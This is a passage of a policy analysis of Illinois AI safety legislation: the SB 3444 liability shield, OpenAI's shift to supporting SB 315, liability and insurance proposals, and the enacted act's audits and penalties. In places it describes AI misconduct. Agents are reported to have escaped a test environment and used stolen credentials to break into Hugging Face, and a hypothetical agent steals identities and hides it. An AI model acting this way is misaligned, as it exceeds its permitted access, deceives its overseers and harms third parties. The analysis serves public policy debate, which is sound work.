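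Vaccines are the closest parallel to the argument about benefits, because a vaccinated child also protects other children. In the 1980s, lawsuits led some manufacturers to stop making childhood vaccines, and Congress set up a compensation program in 1986. The program is funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Injured people file a claim against the government and do not have to show that anyone was careless. If an injury on an official list appears within a set time after vaccination, the program presumes the vaccine caused it. Injured people can turn down the award and sue the manufacturer, but in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design. Manufacturers have this protection only for products that federal regulators have examined and licensed.

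The SAFETY Act of 2002 is closer in subject to SB 3444 because it deals with mass-casualty attacks. After September 11, companies were reluctant to sell technologies such as bomb detectors because victims of the next attack might sue them. Under the act, a company can ask the Department of Homeland Security to review its product. If the department approves the product, it sets how much insurance the company must carry, and the company's liability for a terrorist attack cannot exceed that amount. A company that passes a more demanding review gets a defense that victims can overcome only by showing that the company deceived the department.

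| | What the company gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | A cap on what the nuclear industry owes | Compulsory insurance, a shared fund of about $16 billion and federal safety regulation |
| Vaccine program | Protection from most lawsuits | Compensation without proof of fault, and products that regulators have licensed |
| SAFETY Act | A cap on liability for terrorist attacks, and sometimes a broader defense | Government review of the product and compulsory insurance |
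| SB 3444 | Immunity unless it was reckless or intended the harm | Two published documents, or a protocol and an agreement |

SB 3444's federal testing route was most like these laws, but it did not require a model to pass the tests, whereas the SAFETY Act gives no protection to a company whose product fails the review.

The comparisons have limits. Regulators had decades of data on vaccines, and a bomb detector is meant to stop attacks, while a general-purpose model may help attackers as well as defenders. A fund like the nuclear industry's would also be harder to set up because only a few frontier developers could pay into it. If six companies each promised $2 billion, the fund would total $12 billion, enough to pay $5 million for each of 2,400 deaths.

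### Outside verification and compulsory insurance

Some proposals would give AI developers legal protection if they passed a check by an independent body. In 2025, Dean Ball, one of the writers who later urged safety advocates to accept preemption, proposed that governments license private organizations to certify frontier developers. Certification would protect a developer from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models. SB 813, a California bill from the same year, would have created similar bodies. Its original version would also have given developers a defense in injury suits if one of these bodies had certified the model.

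This would improve on SB 3444, because a developer could fail the check. Its main weakness is that it would depend entirely on the certifier. Material Tech's *Who's Liable for AI Harms?* objected that California's plan would put a high burden on the certifying bodies, because it would effectively remove companies' main incentive to make their systems safe before release. Developers could also shop around for the most lenient certifier. A legislature might reduce both problems by making certification evidence of reasonable care instead of a complete defense, and by letting victims sue careless certifiers. Transformer reported in May 2026 that Connecticut's legislature had passed a voluntary pilot program for "Independent Verification Organizations", which may show how strict such bodies are in practice.

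Compulsory insurance deals more directly with companies that can't pay. If the developer with $1 billion in assets had to buy $4 billion of insurance against the $5 billion disaster, the insurer's expected loss would be $80 million without the monitoring system and $40 million with it. If the insurer lowered the premium by $40 million for a developer that bought the system, the developer would save that amount plus $10 million of its own expected losses. It would save $50 million by spending $40 million on the system, just as it would if it could pay for the whole disaster itself.

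The calculation works only if the insurer can tell how much safer the monitoring system makes the model. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that it can. They point to cyberattack insurance, where insurers had little data because companies kept attacks secret. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, and based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry. Better security therefore did little to reduce a company's premium. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. If an AI insurer charged the same premium with or without the monitoring system, buying the system would save the developer only $10 million, so the developer would not buy it.

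Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurers might help their customers avoid lawsuits without making the models safer, for example by bringing in lawyers to keep records out of court. They prefer laws that, like California's SB 53, require companies to report risks and incidents, partly because insurers could later use the data.

Trout (2025) is more hopeful in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although he says it did not fund the research. He agrees that insurance can make companies less careful, and that a broad requirement to insure all AI risks would do little good. He instead proposes requiring only a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual insurer that they own together. No competitor could undercut this insurer with lax checks, and each developer would have money at stake in the others' safety.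 Trout would also bar developers from relying on "pure captives", insurers that a company owns by itself, since these leave the risk with the company.

Developers might also raise the money from investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which regulators could make compulsory for frontier developers. Investors would put money into a fund and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the fund would pay for losses and the investors would lose some or all of their money. The fund would still be available if the developer went bankrupt. But investors would have to price the same poorly understood risks as insurers, and might demand very high payments.

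### Proposals to increase liability

Weil wants developers to be liable for more than they are now. Harvard College (2026) announced a February 2026 talk in which he was to outline a system based on strict liability, insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

Weil argues for strict liability on the grounds that courts ask too narrow a question when they look for negligence. If the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts also to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a model given how little anyone knew about controlling it. If no known precaution would have prevented the harm, the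 victims might lose their case.

Ramakrishnan disagrees. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, and he thinks they could apply the same reasoning to an AI model. Social norms allow a driver to take the scenic route, but not a company to release a model it cannot control. He found no case in which a developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have good reason to avoid that argument, since it would invite a jury to ask why they released the model. But most cases so far concern chatbots and single users, so it is unclear how courts would treat a catastrophe that surprised the whole industry.

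Ramakrishnan would keep negligence law but make carelessness easier to prove. If a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a human did it, the jury could infer, without expert evidence about what went wrong, that the developer was careless. The developer could still try to show that it took reasonable care. The rule would help victims who cannot find an expert willing to testify against the industry, and careful companies would still have an incentive to prove their care.

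State legislators have introduced bills closer to Weil's view. BillTrack50's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a New York bill, in committee as of January 2026, that would make developers of large models strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using them. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases in which nobody would otherwise be liable. In his example, a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides to steal people's identities and hides what it is doing. The bill would make the developer pay, even though the user had no way of knowing about the theft and the victims may be unable to identify a precaution the developer should have taken.

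The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) is a similar House bill. It bases liability on whether the model's conduct would have been negligent, a deliberate tort or a crime if a human had done it, regardless of how careful the developer was. It does not apply if the user intended the conduct, so the victims of a terrorist who used a model to make a pathogen would have to rely on negligence law. The bill could also reduce a developer's liability in some cases, because it gives the developer an absolute defense, even against existing claims, if the model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job.

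Strict liability still does not help when the disaster is too large for the developer to pay for. Weil proposes charging for that risk earlier, through punitive damages after smaller accidents. He argues in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that developers should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million, but no court could collect $10 trillion from the developer afterward. The model also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a related accident, such as a failed biological attack that kills five people. If courts would add $1 billion in punitive damages after that accident, the developer would expect to pay $100 million for the larger risk and would have a reason to reduce it.

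This is ingenious but would be hard to put into practice. A court would need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and an error of a factor of ten would raise the award by $9 billion or cut it by $900 million. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages will be constitutional. At $5 million for each death, a $1 billion award would be 40 times the ordinary damages. Weil also acknowledges, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that the method fails if a catastrophe is likely to come without a smaller accident first. SB 3444 would not have blocked such awards, because the smaller accidents would usually have fallen below its threshold.

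Ramakrishnan suggests using liability to make developers submit to outside checks. A legislature could make a developer's officers and directors pay compensation personally if the developer wrongfully caused a catastrophe and had not hired competent, independent experts to investigate such risks. It could also impose extra damages on a company that failed to look for harm and disclose it, or that left out a safeguard that a comparable developer used. These penalties would give managers something to lose even if the company was heading for bankruptcy.

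Even so, Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability law would be enough. The directors of an AI company could not pay for a trillion-dollar disaster either, and the threat of personal ruin might make them more secretive. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must give independent parties the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt.

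## OpenAI's reversal and the passage of SB 315

By early May 2026 the Senate had not voted on either SB 3444 or SB 3261. On May 7 its Assignments Committee released SB 315, the dormant lending bill, and on May 11 Senator Edly-Allen filed an amendment that turned it into an AI safety bill, according to LegiScan. The new text had no liability shield and required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to hire an outside auditor every year.

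OpenAI endorsed SB 315 on May 13 in its newsletter, The Prompt. That issue, *Intelligence as a Utility*, gave the bill one paragraph, after a longer endorsement of a federal bill on children's online safety. OpenAI liked SB 315's focus on the most capable models and the worst harms. It also wrote that the bill closely mirrored the frameworks in California and New York, which it regarded as the start of a consistent national framework. It mentioned the audits, which neither of those states requires, without objecting to them. It did not mention SB 3444.

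Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Moore that the company still wanted national standards. Without federal action, she said, state laws like these were "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach". OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. James Hartmann told the Senate Executive Committee that Anthropic supported the bill too, and the committee recommended the amendment 13 to 0.

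### The disavowal

That same week, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote in testimony to the Senate, obtained by Transformer, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She explained that the company had been silent on the safe harbor.

That fits OpenAI's April statements, but the liability shield was the bill's main operative provision. A reader complained in the comments on Transformer's article that OpenAI was now presenting its silence as neutrality.

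The timing also counts against OpenAI. By mid-April, news reports were describing SB 3444 as a liability shield, and Anthropic had publicly opposed it. OpenAI gave Munis a statement for an article about the two companies' disagreement, and one more sentence would have cleared up the misunderstanding. OpenAI waited about a month to do that, until there was another bill it could support.

A more charitable reading is that OpenAI backed the bill for one part of it and expected to negotiate over the rest, as companies often do. The April hearings were for discussion, with no votes scheduled, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that getting legislation right was an iterative process. The company's interest in uniform rules was also consistent. SB 3444 would have accepted the EU code or a federal testing agreement, while SB 315 copied much of the law in California and New York, and either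 approach could save a developer from writing a separate safety plan for Illinois. Still, OpenAI could have asked lawmakers to remove any part it disliked, and nobody has reported that it did so in April. OpenAI was most likely content with the shield until it became an embarrassment, although that is a guess about motives.

The disavowal was also limited. Niedermeyer rejected the safe harbor in SB 3444, but she defended the decision to testify for the bill and, in the passages Transformer quoted, did not withdraw support for the rest of it. This distinction hardly mattered in Illinois, because the bill would have done very little without the safe harbor, but it could matter elsewhere. Niedermeyer complained that people had taken OpenAI's silence as support for "a no liability framework". OpenAI could support a cap on damages, or a safe harbor for developers that passed a demanding audit,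 without contradicting her, because neither would be such a framework. She also did not retract the company's 2025 request for federal liability protections in the quoted passages.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had supported Edly-Allen's proposal since February, told Transformer it was "very good" that two frontier companies were endorsing third-party audits. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, thought this was the first time OpenAI had endorsed such audits in a state bill. He wasn't sure whether the company had come to appreciate the stakes or whether Chris Lehane, its head of public affairs, was "simply reading the room".

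OpenAI probably gave up little by endorsing the bill. It already had to comply with California's law and would soon have to comply with New York's, so the main new burden was the audit. Two weeks later, Hashim wrote in Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that the endorsements suggested the leading companies did not expect compliance to be onerous.

### From SB 3261 to SB 315

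The text of SB 315 seems to combine two bills that Edly-Allen filed on the same day in February, SB 3261 and SB 3312. Transformer described it as a bill first introduced as SB 3261, which is roughly right about the politics but omits SB 3312. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) has the title SB 315 later took, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Like SB 315, it uses the term "frontier AI framework" and sends incident reports to the same state emergency agency. Its official synopsis does not mention outside audits, which were in SB 3261. Edly-Allen appears to have taken the structure from SB 3312 and the audits from SB 3261. She left out SB 3312's plan for a public cloud computing service.

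The Senate considered two full versions of the new bill. On May 11, Edly-Allen filed Amendment 1, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). She replaced it on May 19 with Amendment 2, also titled *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026).

| | SB 3261 | SB 315, Amendment 1 | SB 315, Amendment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Large chatbot providers must publish plans and report deaths and injuries | No provisions | No provisions |
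| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can be the auditor | A "reputable" third party with experts in compliance and AI safety | A third party that performs an independent audit | A third party with demonstrated competence and no financial interest in the developer |
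| First audits | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Publication of the audit report | Not required | Redacted copy | Summary and redacted copy within 30 days |
| Copy the state can see on request | Unredacted | Redacted only where federal law requires | Redacted for trade secrets, security and certain other reasons |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million for each later one | $1 million, then $3 million for each later one |

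Edly-Allen told Moore that she moved to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the negotiations. Moore did not report whose red lines they were. The rules on children remained only in HB 4705, the House counterpart of SB 3261, which Anthropic also supported.

News reports paid less attention to the removal of the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives substantial help with making a nerve agent, and the developer releases it with a warning to users, as its published framework allows. The attorney general could have sued over that release under SB 3261, but under SB 315 the developer would have broken no rule as long as it followed its framework and reported the test results honestly. Removing the ban brought the bill closer to California's law, which doesn't have one.

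SB 315's 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than SB 3261's 15 days, but it applies to fewer incidents. If foreign spies copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 3261 would have required the developer to report the theft. SB 315 covers unauthorized access to the weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under SB 315, the state would learn of such a theft later, if at all, even though attackers could use the stolen model without its developer monitoring them. SB 315 also covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, while SB 3261 covered one that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

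SB 3261 would have let the attorney general update the definitions each year, for example by changing the computing threshold if smaller models became dangerous. Under SB 315 the emergency agency can only recommend such changes to lawmakers.

Moore reported that both companies took part in the talks, but no report attributes any of these cuts to OpenAI. But OpenAI ran the world's best-known chatbot, so it stood to gain from the removal of the rules on children. The bill OpenAI endorsed in May was weaker in several ways than the one Anthropic had backed in April.

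### The changes to the audit

SB 315's audit requirement was weak at first. Amendment 1 required an independent audit "consistent with best practices" but set no qualifications for the auditor, not even SB 3261's requirement to employ experts. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that at the May 13 hearing, Senate Republican leader John Curran said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from doing the job, and the amendment's text did not rule that out.

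Schweikert said Amendment 2 came from requests by Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, but did not say which of them had asked for which changes. Its rules on auditors answered Curran's objection. Auditors needed demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the results.

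Other changes favored the developers. Amendment 1 required auditors to report "any identified instances of noncompliance", while Amendment 2 required them to assess whether the developer had "substantially complied" and to describe only "material deviations". If a developer finished a promised review two days late, the auditor could now omit the delay. This keeps trivial lapses out of the report, but the auditor, whom the developer pays, must decide which ones to omit.

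Amendment 2 also let developers require auditors to read sensitive material on company premises and limit their note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for documents that could help someone steal a model or build a weapon. Limiting what the state can see is harder to defend. If an auditor found that a developer had failed to protect its models from hackers, the developer could argue that the finding was a cybersecurity secret and redact it from the state's copy. The attorney general would then have to enforce the law without some of the best evidence of a violation. The drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, because another clause exempts any that the state holds from public disclosure, but the amendment does not entitle the state to them.

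Amendment 2 delayed the audits to 2028 and also postponed the duty to write and publish a framework until January 1 of that year. MultiState mentioned only the audit delay, which it thought would give AI safety specialists about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

Amendment 2 also required large developers to file yearly disclosure statements identifying their major owners and giving contact details. It added fees to cover the cost of running the law. Cities and counties could not regulate frontier models themselves. The emergency agency could let developers comply with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois act, but only if the federal alternative also required outside audits. Signing the EU code would not count as compliance with the act.

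The addition most relevant to the liability dispute was a clause stating that the act creates no private right of action. This means that a family cannot sue a developer simply for breaking the act, for example by failing to publish its framework. Schweikert's article said the clause clarified that the bill created no civil liability, which is too broad, because the attorney general can still seek civil penalties. Both versions of SB 315 also state that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so victims could still bring the negligence suits that SB 3444 would have blocked.

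Edly-Allen then filed two short amendments. Amendment 3 deleted a sentence that would have stopped local governments from regulating how businesses tell consumers that they use AI. Amendment 4 deleted two sentences about companies that modify someone else's model, which said that the original developer would not count as the developer of the modified version and that the company that modified it would count only if it independently met the bill's definition.

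### The opposition

The main opponents were TechNet and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and smaller AI companies backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Jeremy Kudon, the coalition's executive director, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. This was a weak argument, because the audits applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford lawyers.

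Kudon's answer was that AI companies were growing so fast that $500 million was "actually not that much money". He also worried that companies adapting other developers' models could fall within the definition of a frontier developer. Deleting the two sentences on modified models did not help settle whether they did, but even a covered startup would not need an audit until its revenue passed the threshold.

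His objection about uniformity was stronger. He said the industry had wanted three states to follow the same framework in the first year or so of frontier AI laws, and that the audits broke with that principle. OpenAI had praised SB 315 for matching the other two states' laws, but its audit requirement did not match them. Whether this is a good reason to oppose the bill depends on how useful the audits are. A developer can use the same framework in all three states and pay for one extra audit, which is a much smaller burden than writing three frameworks.

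The most serious objection was that nobody was qualified to do the audits. Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) reported that Kudon told lawmakers no U.S. company was accredited to audit frontier models. On May 20, after Edly-Allen had added the new rules on auditors, TechNet's Ninia Linero said Illinois would still be asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certifications.

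Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that lawmakers had looked into this. He told Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, that a growing group of small specialist firms could do the work, as could the large international accounting firms. A firm can be capable without being accredited, so this is consistent with Kudon's point. But without accreditation, a developer can choose among firms of very different quality, and the state has no simple way to tell them apart.

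Linero's point about subjectivity applies to some parts of the audit more than others. An auditor can check from company records whether a developer ran the tests it promised and published the results. Whether its internal controls are adequate, or a deviation is "material", is much more a matter of opinion. Financial auditors make such judgments too, but they have had decades to develop standards for them. OpenAI acknowledged the lack of standards for AI audits in the week it endorsed SB 315, when it called for CAISI, the federal testing center, to develop them.

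Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, considered the bill a positive step but a low baseline. He told Schweikert that its requirements were modest compared with the scale of the technology. He worried that rules lawmakers had chosen because they could get them passed might become the long-term norm.

### The votes

The Executive Committee recommended Amendment 2 by 13 votes to 0 on May 20. Curran and Bill Cunningham, the sponsor of SB 3444, both voted yes, according to the roll call in the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026). The next day the Senate adopted all four amendments and passed the bill 52 to 5.

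The House had been working on its own bills, and in mid-May Moore was unsure whether the two chambers could agree. Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch picked up SB 315 the day it arrived and handed it to Didech, the sponsor of HB 4705. LegiScan lists one divided House vote on the bill, a 66 to 29 vote on May 25 to suspend Rule 21, which requires advance notice of committee hearings. The House Executive Committee approved the bill 12 to 0 on May 26, and the full House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27.

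The House made no changes, so the Senate did not have to vote again. This may help explain why Didech did not add the child protections from his own bill. Any amendment would have sent SB 315 back to the Senate four days before the House's end-of-May deadline for final action.

Didech filed a motion to reconsider the vote on the day the bill passed and withdrew it on May 29. The record includes no reason for the motion and lists the bill as passed by both houses only after the withdrawal. Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to a super PAC whose funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, announced its support for SB 315 only after it had passed, according to Transformer. Governor JB Pritzker had already said on the evening of the House vote that he looked forward to signing the bill. He signed it on July 6, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency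 and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

### The end of SB 3444

SB 3444 missed a deadline and went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, the day after the Senate passed SB 315. No senator ever had to vote on its liability shield. The return was not a judgment on the shield, because SB 3312 missed the same deadline and went back the same day, even though Edly-Allen had just won a 52–5 vote for a bill much like SB 3312.

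As of mid-June, the Illinois General Assembly listed no further action on SB 3444. The committee could still release it, but no one seems likely to ask for that. OpenAI had disowned the bill's central provision, and Cunningham became a co-sponsor of SB 315 in the last week of May.

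## What the Illinois law of July 2026 requires

SB 315 became law as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. Most of its requirements take effect in 2027, but the two most demanding, the safety framework and the yearly audit, take effect in 2028.

### Who must comply, and from when

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, uses the same thresholds as California's law. The threshold for a frontier developer is 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. That total includes affiliates' revenue, even if it doesn't come from AI. A small subsidiary that trained one frontier model would therefore be a large frontier developer if its parent were a retailer with $2 billion in sales.

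Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a growing company gets some warning. If a start-up with a frontier model earned $300 million in 2028 and $700 million in 2029, it would become a large frontier developer in January 2030, and the audit requirement would apply 90 days later.

| Duty | Who has it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | January 1, 2027 |
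| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use of models | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
| File a disclosure statement and pay fees | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
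| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after becoming one, if later |

Only the framework and audit requirements start in 2028, although Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, gave that year as the start of the whole law. In 2027, a large developer's transparency reports must therefore summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, a year before Illinois requires it to have a framework. This should cause little trouble, because California already requires one from the same companies.

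### Plans, reports and incidents

The framework must cover much the same topics as California's, including how the developer reviews its precautions before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

The act does not set a minimum level of safety, and it lets developers weaken their frameworks. A company that has promised six months of testing can cut that to six weeks if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The state could not block the change, though critics could attack it.

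Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role outsiders played in them. Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires these summaries to be machine-readable, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

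A developer must report a critical safety incident to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2029 the agency must give lawmakers and the governor an anonymized summary every year.

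The definition of an incident leaves out some alarming events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). Even if the act had been in force, OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in to Illinois. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attorney general's account mentions neither. The break-in could also have counted if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to elicit deception and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

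Attorney General Kwame Raoul, who will enforce the act, cited the break-in that September when he and other attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI and preserve states' ability to oversee the industry.

From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a disclosure statement on file. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company has to name only owners of 50% or more, so one with no such owner would name nobody. The emergency agency can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file a statement or leaves false information uncorrected.

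The whistleblower rules protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the act or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also let them report problems anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with its directors, except any director accused in a report. These rules follow California's. New York's law has no equivalent, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

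The act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act, which covers other employees, to forbid retaliation for disclosing a violation. The new clause does not specify who must receive the disclosure. An engineer who went to a newspaper might therefore be protected, although a court could read the clause more narrowly.

The enacted text also keeps the ban on local regulation of frontier models.

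### How an audit works

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for its ability to help make a pathogen, that no more than 40 employees will have access to the weights of unreleased models, and that a safety committee will consider the test results before it approves a release.

The developer first chooses an auditor. It does not need the state's approval and can hire the same firm every year. As the May amendments provided, the auditor must have demonstrated competence, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other.

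The act does not define "financial interest." The term would clearly exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer. The audit fee alone cannot disqualify a firm, since the act expressly allows it. It is less clear whether the act would exclude a laboratory that earned half its income from testing the developer's models.

The developer must then give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. Here the auditor would probably want the laboratory's reports, the access logs for the weights and the committee's minutes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take few notes. If the developer refuses to hand over the logs, the act provides no quick way to settle the dispute, but the auditor must describe in its report the information it reviewed.

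The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries about internal use, misleading statements and redactions. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections, so Levi and colleagues' description of the audit as covering the act's obligations generally is too broad. An auditor could still come across an unreported incident, because the framework must explain how the developer responds to incidents and the developer must follow it.

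The auditor must also assess the developer's "internal controls" in detail, including the authority of the senior staff in charge. DLA Piper points out that the act does not define the term. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, suggests these controls could include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight and a set procedure for reporting serious incidents to senior managers. In the example, the auditor might ask whether the committee can stop a release even if the chief executive objects.

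Suppose the auditor finds that the laboratory tested only three of four new models, and that 55 employees had access to the weights for a month. The auditor has to decide whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The missed test is almost certainly material, but auditors could disagree about the 15 extra employees. The report, which the lead auditor signs, must also explain the auditor's methods and list everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest.

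The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general by the same deadline. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, so it might publish the finding about the missed test but remove the one about the weights. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

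DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly entitles a state body to the full report. The attorney general could probably obtain it through the usual exchange of evidence in a lawsuit, but he would first need grounds to sue.

A bad finding has no automatic consequences. The developer does not have to follow the recommendations or withdraw the untested model, and the attorney general does not have to act. But a developer that breaks its own framework violates the act, so the attorney general could read about the missed test and seek a penalty. The developer's customers and insurers could read about it too.

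The act requires developers to "annually retain" an auditor from January 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. If a developer hired its first auditor in December 2028, the public might not see the report until well into 2029.

### Following a plan and being safe

The auditor could truthfully report that this developer had complied even if the committee approved a model's release after seeing that the model gave substantial help with making a pathogen.

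Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged this limit when Pritzker signed it. He told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework, have an evaluator confirm it, and still release something risky. He called the law "a huge step forward" and said the next step would be for outsiders to evaluate the risks themselves and judge when a model is ready for release.

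*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, defends the narrower audit as a modest requirement that suits current knowledge, because experts still disagree about how to measure safety. That defense is reasonable for now, since two competent auditors should agree on whether a test took place but might not agree on whether a model that passed it is safe enough to release.

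The defense depends on developers making promises that someone can check. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights complains that some existing frameworks contain statements such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A company can keep that promise without ever consulting an expert. Like SB 3444, the act gives companies a reason to promise little. SB 3261 would have required auditors to list the parts of a plan that were too unclear to check, but the enacted law does not.

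### Penalties

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The penalties apply if the developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement, skips the audit, does not report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they do not face these penalties.

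The act does not explain how to count violations. If a developer promised ten tests and ran none, the attorney general could count one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or ten, with a combined maximum of $28 million. The difference could decide whether the penalty matters to a company with billions in revenue. If an audit cost $5 million and skipping it counted as one violation, skipping it would be cheaper even at the maximum penalty for a repeat violation, though the developer would be openly breaking the law.

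These penalties do not apply to retaliation against whistleblowers. An employee fired for reporting a violation could probably sue under the Whistleblower Act instead.

Penalties are the act's only remedy when a developer doesn't follow its framework. The act does not authorize a court order to stop a release, and the money goes into a fund run by the attorney general, not to anyone the model has harmed.

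### What victims can sue for

The act bars private suits over breaches of its rules, but Section 30 preserves existing rights and remedies. Victims can therefore still sue for negligence, and for product liability where courts allow it.

Suppose a developer carelessly cuts its monitoring team after releasing a model, and a terrorist then uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 300 people. SB 3444 could have blocked a negligence suit by the victims' families. The new law does not block it, though proving causation would be as difficult as before.

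If the developer had promised in its framework to keep the team, the attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. At $5 million for each death, the families' claims would total $1.5 billion. For a disaster of this size, if the developer can afford to pay, ordinary negligence law gives it a much stronger reason to be careful than the act's penalties do.

The act may also make negligence easier to prove, because Illinois courts generally accept the violation of a safety law as evidence of negligence. The clause on private suits only denies people a new right to sue, so it probably does not stop them from using a violation as evidence in an ordinary negligence case. The published audit reports could help them find violations. A developer could also show a jury several years of good reports as evidence that it took care. The jury could reject that evidence,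 whereas SB 3444 would have made developers immune from negligence claims if they met its conditions.

### Objections to the audits

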